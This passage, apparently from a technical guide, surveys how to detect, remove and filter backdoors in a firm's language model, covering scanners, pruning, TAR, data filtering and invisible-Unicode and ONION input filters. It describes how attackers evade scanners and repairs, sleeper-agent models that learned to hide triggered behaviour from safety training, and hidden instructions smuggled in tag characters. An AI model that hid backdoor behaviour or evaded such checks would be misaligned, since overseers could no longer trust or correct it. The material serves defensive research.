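The final test also depends on the behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For code, the scanner checks the answers with a program that detects known types of security flaw, and it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed answers.

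The scanner can therefore work without knowing the trigger or the exact response in advance, but it does need a test suited to the kind of harm. If a backdoor made the firm's chat model give customers plausible but wrong delivery dates, neither test would probably catch it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could design further tests.

### Triggers that work when incomplete

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these fuzzy triggers. They tested random selections of tokens from the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is five tokens long including its vertical bars. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama 3.1, three or more tokens usually worked. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

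The scanner found some backdoors that a search for the exact trigger would have missed, because inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond a vertical bar, yet it produced the hostile sentence every time.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using the two backdoors from the Sleeper Agents experiments. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

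Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all thirteen. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner extracted the trigger but ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above it. Those pieces also affect the model strongly, but they didn't activate the backdoor when placed in the prompt. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected fragments.

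Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the fixed-output models:

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

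BAIT's figures don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, but they would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation may have included an extra model in each family. If so, BAIT may have come closer to Microsoft's scanner than the table shows. BAIT also often scored some other text above the real target, so it needed a language model to identify which text was suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact hostile sentence.

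Of the three scanners, only Microsoft's was tested on the insecure-code backdoor. The backdoor has no fixed response, so BAIT can't look for it, and the available version of ICLScan didn't support code.

The firm's model has 8 billion parameters, which is within the range that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. The firm has the weights, which the scanner needs to measure attention. A customer who only uses the firm's chat page couldn't run the scanner.

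However, these tests used heavy poisoning. For the fixed-output backdoor, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the backdoor through fine-tuning, and the first step of their method works only if the model has memorised some of the poisoned data. They did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, such as those of Souly and colleagues, where the poison was a tiny part of the data.

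The scanner also looks for a fixed string, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and that nobody has tried it on models that also handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Feeding a model's output back to it

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a simpler method that needs neither weights nor probabilities. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its last answer. If an answer matches any item on a list of malicious outputs, the tester flags the model.

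They planted backdoors in six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. At least one chain exposed a backdoor in five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded (19.2%), but a tester needs only one success per model. If each chain has a chance π of succeeding and the chains are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − (1 − π)²⁰.

For π = 5%, this is 64%. Sending the same opening message ten times, without feeding back the answers, exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 model-message pairs.

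The method seems to work for the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Putting the model's answer where a user's message should be leads the model to generate something a user might say. In one chain that began with a question about Python, the model's answers got shorter until they only offered help. The model then generated a request for database credentials, which triggered the backdoor at the next step.

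Hasan and Hossain caution that 80% of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, far more than in a realistic attack. Most of the user messages the model learned from were triggers, so it was likely to generate a trigger itself. They did not test lower rates. Their backdoors also produced explicit labels naming the type of attack, which are easy to recognise, and a real attacker would probably choose something less obvious.

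Two chains raised false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2, when the model mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92%, meaning that 23 of the 25 chains that raised an alarm were on backdoored models. But if one alarm is enough to reject a model, the method rejects five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones, so its precision per model is 83%.

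Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and cut the number of queries by 60%. But Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so it needs a fresh test.

### Attackers who know the scanner

An attacker can run a published scanner on a backdoored model and release the model only if it passes. This might not take much skill. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each combination of model and method three times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. With both training methods they tried, the scanner caught two of the three DeepSeek versions and missed one. If it misses 5 in 41 overall, an attacker who kept training new versions would need about eight attempts on average to get one through.

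A more capable attacker could train against the properties the scanner measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so the scanner would no longer be helped by the backdoor responding to inexact versions. Hasan and Hossain note that similar training can let a backdoor evade BAIT.

The value of a clean result therefore depends on who made the model. Suppose that 1% of the models the firm might download contain a backdoor and that the scanner never flags a clean one:

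| Share of backdoors that the scanner catches | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 88%, as in Microsoft's fixed-output tests | 0.12% |
| 10%, against an attacker who tested with it | 0.90% |

A clean scan makes a backdoor about eight times less likely in the first case but barely changes the odds in the second. A positive result is much stronger evidence, because the scanner supplies a candidate trigger that the firm can test itself.

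Using several scanners makes the attacker's job harder, since the backdoored model has to pass all of them. The firm should scan the model again after fine-tuning, in case its own data was poisoned or fine-tuning activated a dormant backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions in cryptography. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

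"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. What the proofs cover depends on what the inspector can see:

| Inspector's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send inputs and read outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Sees all the weights and training data | Random Fourier feature models | Certain lattice problems are hard |
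| Sees all the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on such functions, and the first construction uses a signature as the trigger. A small network runs beside the classifier and checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the network changes the classifier's answer. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that activates the backdoor. If that were feasible, the signatures on the firm's model files would not protect them either.

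An inspector with the weights might notice the checking network, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. But the inspector still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

The other two constructions are hidden even from someone who can see all the weights. Both kinds of model begin with a layer of random numbers, and the attacker tampers only with how those numbers are generated. In a random Fourier feature model, the first layer computes a set of cosines, and the sign of their sum, weighted by learned values, determines whether the model answers yes or no. The attacker's numbers look random, but adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, and so the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from properly generated ones would require solving a problem at least as hard as those on which some modern encryption relies.

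This backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key and use it. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

The proofs for inspectors with full access don't apply directly to the firm's language model. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), they cover single-layer networks whose honest weights follow a known random distribution, unlike the weights of a pre-trained model. The same paper describes a later construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers language models, but calls the cryptographic tool it needs, indistinguishability obfuscation, impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), that construction also requires honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary models don't have.

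*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to pre-trained image classifiers. It also cites backdoors in language models that no efficient tester could activate, even with access to the weights, although the weights might reveal that something was there. A scanner such as Microsoft's flags a model only after finding a candidate trigger that changes the model's behaviour, so it couldn't confirm such a backdoor.

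Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive fine-tuning, but the firm would probably notice that its fine-tuning had no effect at all.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, shows that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

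Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after dividing by n) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5 modulo 100, a user can pick a random number, say 40, and ask the program for 7 + 40 = 47 and 5 − 40 = 65 (modulo 100). Asking for 47 + 65 then gives 12. All three answers are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the errors almost disappear, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

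The same idea works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. Suppose an attacker submits an input on which the backdoor makes the model output 500. The defender runs the model on two other inputs instead, chosen at random from a line through the attacker's input. If these are 6 and 10 units away and the outputs are 16 and 20, the output rises by 1 per unit, so extrapolating back gives 10 for the attacker's input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs.

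The defender has to choose the random points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical input. A model that is accurate on average will then usually answer correctly. Points close to the attacker's input would be less safe, because the attacker could have corrupted the model's answers throughout that area.

The basic method needs no training examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. But the possible error grows in proportion to the number of features, because extending the line magnifies small errors at the two points. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true data is harmless.

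These guarantees have three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of fresh, correctly labelled examples.
- The defender must know how typical inputs are distributed. The proofs mostly assume that they are spread evenly over a known range.
- The correct answers must be close to a suitable function. Besides linear functions, the proofs cover polynomials and "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees.

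The last condition depends on the task's correct answers rather than on the model, so an attacker who supplies only the model can't break it. The task of a simple scoring model might meet it. Nobody has shown that the correct replies to customers' messages follow the kind of function it requires, so the firm can't use these proofs to clean its chat model.

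## Removing backdoors and making models harder to modify

If the firm suspects that its model contains a backdoor, it can discard the model or try to repair it. Repair means changing the weights, either by further training or by pruning, which removes or weakens some of the network's units. This is one kind of model hardening, but people also use the term for two other goals:

| Goal | What the attacker does | Typical defence |
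|---|---|---|
| Robustness to hostile inputs | Sends crafted inputs to a model without changing it | Training on examples of such inputs |
| Backdoor removal | Changed the weights before the firm received them | Pruning or further training |
| Resistance to retraining | Obtains the weights and trains them further | Simulating attacks during training, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data |

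A model hardened against one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) retrained two versions of Llama 3 on harmful data and then tried to jailbreak them. Jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary version and 84.8% of the time against a version trained to resist them.

### Pruning idle units

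Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed an early removal method for image and speech classifiers in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They assumed that a backdoor mostly uses units that do little on ordinary inputs. The defender therefore:

1. runs clean examples through the model and records how active each unit is on average;
2. removes units from a late layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean examples begins to fall;
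3. fine-tunes the remaining network on clean examples.

Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker can remove the idle units first, train the backdoor into the active ones, and then put the idle units back as decoys, so that the defender prunes only the decoys. Fine-tuning also changes the active units, so it can weaken a backdoor that pruning misses. Combining pruning with fine-tuning didn't require the defender to know the trigger, and in the best case it cut the attack success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

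### Safety training that left backdoors in place

Fine-tuning is less dependable on language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted the two backdoors that Microsoft's researchers later used to test their scanner. One produces a hostile sentence and the other insecure code. The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers.
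- Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a second model rates as helpful and harmless.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing out that reasoning.

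Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model already gives good answers, so the training has little to correct. Adversarial training did provoke the hostile sentence, but with prompts that lacked the real trigger. The model could satisfy this training either by dropping the behaviour altogether or by limiting it to the exact trigger, and it learned to limit it. It then responded safely to the testers' prompts, but the real trigger still worked.

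### Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning

A newer pruning method looks for units that react to a trigger instead of units that sit idle. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, designed it for backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. They noticed that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity look more like its response to a harmless one. Their tool, DeCNIP, uses this to search for a substitute trigger:

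1. It puts three neutral tokens in front of harmful requests. It then swaps tokens repeatedly, looking for a string that makes the model's output resemble its output on harmless prompts.
2. It tries the string on 50 harmful requests and keeps it if the model obeys often enough.
3. It compares each unit's average activation with and without the strings it has kept, and flags units whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.
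4. It multiplies the flagged units' weights by a small factor, so that they have little influence on the answer.

For Llama 3.1, DeCNIP counted a rise as sharp if it was more than both 1.5 and 25% of the normal value. It would flag a unit that went from 2 to 5, but not one that went from 8 to 9. On average, it changed about 0.1% of the units.

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on four backdoors in each of five models, using 712 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate with the attackers' original triggers. The safety fine-tuning column shows an ordinary defence for comparison:

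| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

DeCNIP cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 65.2% to 2.5%. With the substitute triggers that DeCNIP had found itself, the average after repair was 2.9%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

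Safety fine-tuning worked about as well on Gemma and the two Qwen models but left more than half of the attacks working on the Llama models. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which of these results it got.

DeCNIP's search doesn't use the real trigger, but in step 2 the researchers required a string to succeed at least 90% as often as that trigger. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger's success rate, so the firm would have to guess a threshold. It would also have to choose the factor in step 4 carefully, because the paper's tests show that too small a factor badly damages the model. The paper lists the factor as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

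All four attacks were older than DeCNIP, so nobody had designed them to evade it. An attacker who knew the method could try to spread a backdoor over many units, so that no single unit changed enough for DeCNIP to flag. The search looks only for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, so it would probably miss a backdoor that made the firm's model give wrong delivery dates. Finding such a string also does not prove that the model has a backdoor, since similar searches can find strings that jailbreak clean models.

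### Locphylax: overwriting an unknown backdoor

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, do without a search. Their method, Locphylax, plants new backdoors in the suspect model and then removes them, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor goes too:

1. The defender chooses two triggers and trains the model to answer "What can I say" whenever either appears. The training also pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers together in its last layer.
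2. The attacker's trigger often starts to produce the same harmless phrase, because the model now handles all the triggers in a similar way.
3. The defender trains the model to give correct answers to inputs that contain the defender's own triggers. This tends to correct its response to the attacker's trigger as well.

The main tests used models that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker's backdoor added "Aha" to the start of the answer, and its trigger was a word, a phrase or a passage of Shakespeare. These are the average attack success rates:

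| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on clean reviews didn't fall for any of the three models. The paper's headline figure is an average success rate of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but that average covers only the film-review task. Lin and colleagues separately tested other backdoors, including some that attackers had planted by editing the weights directly, and report success rates of at most 8.25% afterwards.

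Locphylax did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. The attack still succeeded 23.1% of the time, perhaps because a sentence structure has less in common with the defender's fixed phrases than particular words do.

The defender needs clean examples of the model's task but doesn't need to know the trigger. Lin and colleagues also tested what they call an adaptive attack, in which the model first refuses a harmful request and then answers it. None of the 26 attempts succeeded after the repair, though a true success rate of up to about 11% could produce the same result. The attack changed only where the harmful text appeared. A stronger test would use an attacker who knew about Locphylax and trained the backdoor to stay separate from any backdoor the defender might add.

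### BackFlush: learning and forgetting harmless data

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, tested Locphylax on a wider range of backdoors and found that the backdoors still worked 13% to 27% of the time. Their own method adds harmless data instead of new backdoors. The defender trains the model on general knowledge questions and a set of science questions, then makes it forget the science questions while continuing to train it on the general knowledge questions. They report that this also removes existing backdoors.

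They tried two ways of making the model forget. One, called gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the science questions. The other rotates the model's internal representation of them, h, until it points the opposite way from its starting direction, h₀. It does this by minimising

1 − cos(h, −h₀).

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. The loss therefore starts at 2 and falls to 0 once the representation has reversed. Gradient ascent has no such limit, so it can keep damaging the model.

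The researchers tested triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and other patterns. Gradient ascent cut attack success from 95–99% to 1–4%, but it raised perplexity from about 6 to 10–14, so the models became worse at predicting ordinary text. Rotation cut success below 1% and kept perplexity at about 6–7.

These results need an independent check. For three of the trigger types, the success rate and clean accuracy before treatment match, to two decimal places, the averages Lin and colleagues published for three different models on a different task. *BackFlush* doesn't explain the match. Its text also describes the Llama and Qwen models as having about 1 billion parameters, but its main results table lists them as having 8 and 7 billion.

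A backdoor can be removed without knowing its trigger. BackFlush also checks whether a model needs repair by training it and a clean model on a new backdoor and comparing their early errors. A model that already has a backdoor should start with a lower error. The firm may not have a clean model it trusts for this comparison.

Rachapudi and colleagues didn't test BackFlush against an attacker who knew about it, but their results on watermarks suggest one approach such an attacker could try. A watermark here is a secret trigger and response that a developer adds to prove ownership, and the paper says it works in the same way as a backdoor. The rotation version of BackFlush removed the backdoors but kept the watermark, so an attacker who planted a backdoor the way developers plant watermarks might be able to preserve it, though nobody has shown this.

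### TAR: simulating attacks during training

The firm's customers can't retrain its model through a chat page. Resistance to retraining matters more to developers who publish their weights, since anyone can download the model and train away its refusals. This resistance could also slow down someone who stole the firm's copy.

Tamirisa and colleagues developed an early method for large language models, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses dangerous knowledge. TAR then strengthens it with two nested training loops:

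1. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it on dangerous material for 64 steps. Each step is one update to the weights.
2. The developer measures how well the attack worked and calculates a change to the weights that would make it less effective.
3. In the outer loop, the developer applies that change to the original model, together with another that preserves its normal abilities.
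4. The developer discards the copy and repeats the process, up to 750 times, with different attacks.

With θ for the original weights, the training looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_normal(θ).

L_safe is low when the safeguard survives an attack, and L_normal is low when the model still performs well on harmless text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. An exact calculation would work out how each change to θ alters every later step of the attack. That would take a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates it by calculating the change on the attacked copy and applying it directly to the original.

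The choice of L_safe made a large difference. Maximising the attacker's error helped the model resist only the first few steps, after which it quickly recovered the dangerous knowledge. Making the copy's predictions on dangerous text as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually blocked the attack throughout its 64 steps.

They tested TAR on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most ran for 500 steps. The table shows scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, where guessing gives 25%, and on general knowledge:

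| Subject | Dangerous questions, no defence | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

An older safeguard called RMU also reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions at first, to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR held up much better on average, though it lowered general knowledge scores by about 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model.

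Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some attacks that differed from those used in its training, including fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small set of weights. An attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works, so an average over 26 attacks overstates the protection.

### Later tests of tamper-resistant safeguards

Other researchers soon found TAR less robust. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two evaluations in which TAR struggled against fine-tuning attacks and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. In one of them, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to limit their claims to well-defined attacks they have examined rigorously.

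In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 21 models, five of which had extra defences. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, trying 40 settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full and convincing answer. They excluded attacks that reduced a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value.

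Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

One of the nine attacks trained the model to give harmful answers when a backdoor trigger was present. This attack scored 0.79 on average, so the safeguards didn't reliably stop an attacker from adding this kind of backdoor either.

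Some defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, it cut the harmfulness score on one Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama 3 model only from 0.56 to 0.41. The weaker attack is closer to what the firm might face if a few customers planted harmful conversations in its records. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness scores were still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

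*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers can use methods simpler than retraining to draw out harmful knowledge that these safeguards leave in the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Their filter looks for a subject, biological threats, rather than for poisoned examples, and works in two stages:

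1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those that it judges to contain dangerous knowledge. This spares harmless biology papers that happen to use the listed terms.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining set.

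The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood in the same study.

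The comparison with TAR's 500 steps is only rough, because the models, data and step sizes differed. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found developers often reported resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers had confirmed several hundred at most. The figure of 10,000 steps comes from the filter's own developers, so it too needs outside confirmation. The 300 million tokens are also only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, so an attacker could train for longer.

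Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material, helped with this. But no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

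Filtering also works only for behaviour that depends on specialist knowledge. Giving customers wrong delivery dates takes no such knowledge, so filtering wouldn't stop an intruder from training that backdoor into the firm's weights. A signature check would detect the altered file when the server next loaded it.

### Signing and testing the changed model

All these methods produce new weights, even DeCNIP, which changes only about one unit in a thousand. The old signature no longer matches, so the firm has to sign the repaired file again. The firm should keep the original file and its signature so it can compare the two models and undo a bad repair.

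The old test results no longer apply either. The TAR model's low score on MMLU-Pro shows how much ability a model can lose when it is hardened, and a small test may miss a smaller loss. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a score of 45% a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A firm that wanted to detect a loss of 2 points would need a longer test. The test should also include questions from the firm's own customers, since a model could become less accurate about deliveries but not about general knowledge.

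If a scanner has found a candidate trigger, the firm can measure how often it works before and after the repair. The firm should also test shortened and altered versions, because backdoors often respond to them. A firm that has used Locphylax should check that the two triggers it planted no longer produce "What can I say". If the firm has no candidate trigger, good answers to ordinary prompts are weak evidence that the repair worked, as the Sleeper Agents experiments showed.

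The firm should run these tests on the exact version it plans to serve, after any fine-tuning and quantisation. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, so tests run before the firm's own fine-tuning are not enough.

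## Filtering inputs that look suspicious

A backdoor that survives scanning and repair does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, so the firm can try to remove triggers from customers' messages or reject messages that contain them. The firm usually doesn't know what the trigger is, so most filters look for text that seems out of place.

### Limits on type, size and format

Ordinary validation checks that an input has the form the application expects. The firm's chat page might accept only text and reject anything over 2,000 characters. A separate box for parcel numbers might accept only exactly ten digits, which would stop anyone from sending a trigger phrase through it. The chat page can't be that strict, because customers need to write sentences.

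Size limits can remove triggers by accident. When a conversation gets too long, many applications drop or summarise part of it before passing it to the model. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how often this removes a trigger by putting harmless marker strings into conversations, shortening the conversations in several common ways, and checking whether the strings were still among the tokens the model would receive. When only the most recent tokens were kept, a string at the start survived in 21% of trials and one at the end in 94%.

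These tests used limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens, so an application with a higher limit would remove fewer triggers. An attacker can also put the trigger in the latest message, which the application is likely to keep. The accidental losses matter more for testing, because a tester may conclude that a model did not respond to a trigger when it never received it. The post therefore recommends recording the final tokens.

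### Normalising text and removing invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that don't appear on screen. An attacker can use them as a trigger in a sentence that looks normal to a human reader. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It found that 130 were invisible in all three, though some of these may show up in other programs.

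AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes 128 invisible "tag" characters, originally meant to label a text's language. Attackers can use them to hide instructions to a model. A few lines of code can delete them, but Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection* warns that this can also remove legitimate characters. Some flag emojis, such as Scotland's, contain tags.

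Normalisation replaces variants of a character with a standard form. A common version, NFKC, turns a full-width "Ａ" into an ordinary "A". It would disrupt a trigger made of unusual letter forms, but it leaves tag characters in place, according to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*. The firm has to delete those separately. The same article notes that attackers can also hide text in other invisible characters, so the firm needs a broader rule, which should still keep line breaks and the joining characters that some languages and emojis need.

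*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the text before and after normalisation and raising an alert if normalisation has removed hidden characters. It also advises developers to make the filter and the model handle Unicode in the same way. Otherwise the filter could approve one text while the model receives another. The firm probably shouldn't block every customer whose message triggers an alert, because people can unknowingly paste invisible characters from websites. It can instead delete and log the characters, then answer the rest of the message.

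This cleaning reliably removes the characters on the firm's list, but it does not remove a trigger made of ordinary letters, such as a rare word.

### ONION: deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter for rare words. It uses a second language model to measure perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of n words, if the model gives each word a probability of p(w) based on the words before it, the perplexity is

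(p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(wₙ))^(−1/n).

If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. (Language models actually work on tokens, but words make the example simpler.)

ONION first computes the perplexity of the whole message, p₀. It then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of what is left, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold, then passes the remaining text to the model.

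Suppose a customer sends "Where is my cf parcel", where "cf" is the trigger. With made-up probabilities, the perplexity of the whole message is

(0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.00001 × 0.001)^(−1/5) ≈ 190.

Without "cf", "parcel" is easier to predict, and the perplexity is

(0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01)^(−1/4) ≈ 22.

The score for "cf" is therefore about 168. Removing "parcel" instead would lower the perplexity only to about 126. With a threshold of 100, ONION would delete only "cf". With a threshold of 0, it would also delete "parcel", and the model would have to answer "Where is my".

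In practice, the scores of triggers and harmless words overlap. In the paper's examples from film reviews, the trigger "tq" scored 211 and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, but the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90. A filter with a threshold low enough to remove "mb" would also remove "soccer".

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two older kinds of language model, BiLSTM and BERT, which sorted texts into categories. Across the main tests, ONION cut attack success by an average of 56 percentage points (the paper's introduction reports an average cut of over 40%). It lowered accuracy on clean text by about 1 point. In one test with BERT and a rare-word trigger, ONION found the trigger in 76% of the poisoned reviews, and the attack succeeded in all the others.

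ONION did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence. On film reviews, it cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on BERT from 100% to about 40%, but a sentence trigger still worked about 76% of the time. The words of an inserted sentence fit together, so removing one may not make the text much easier to predict.

### ONION on newer language models

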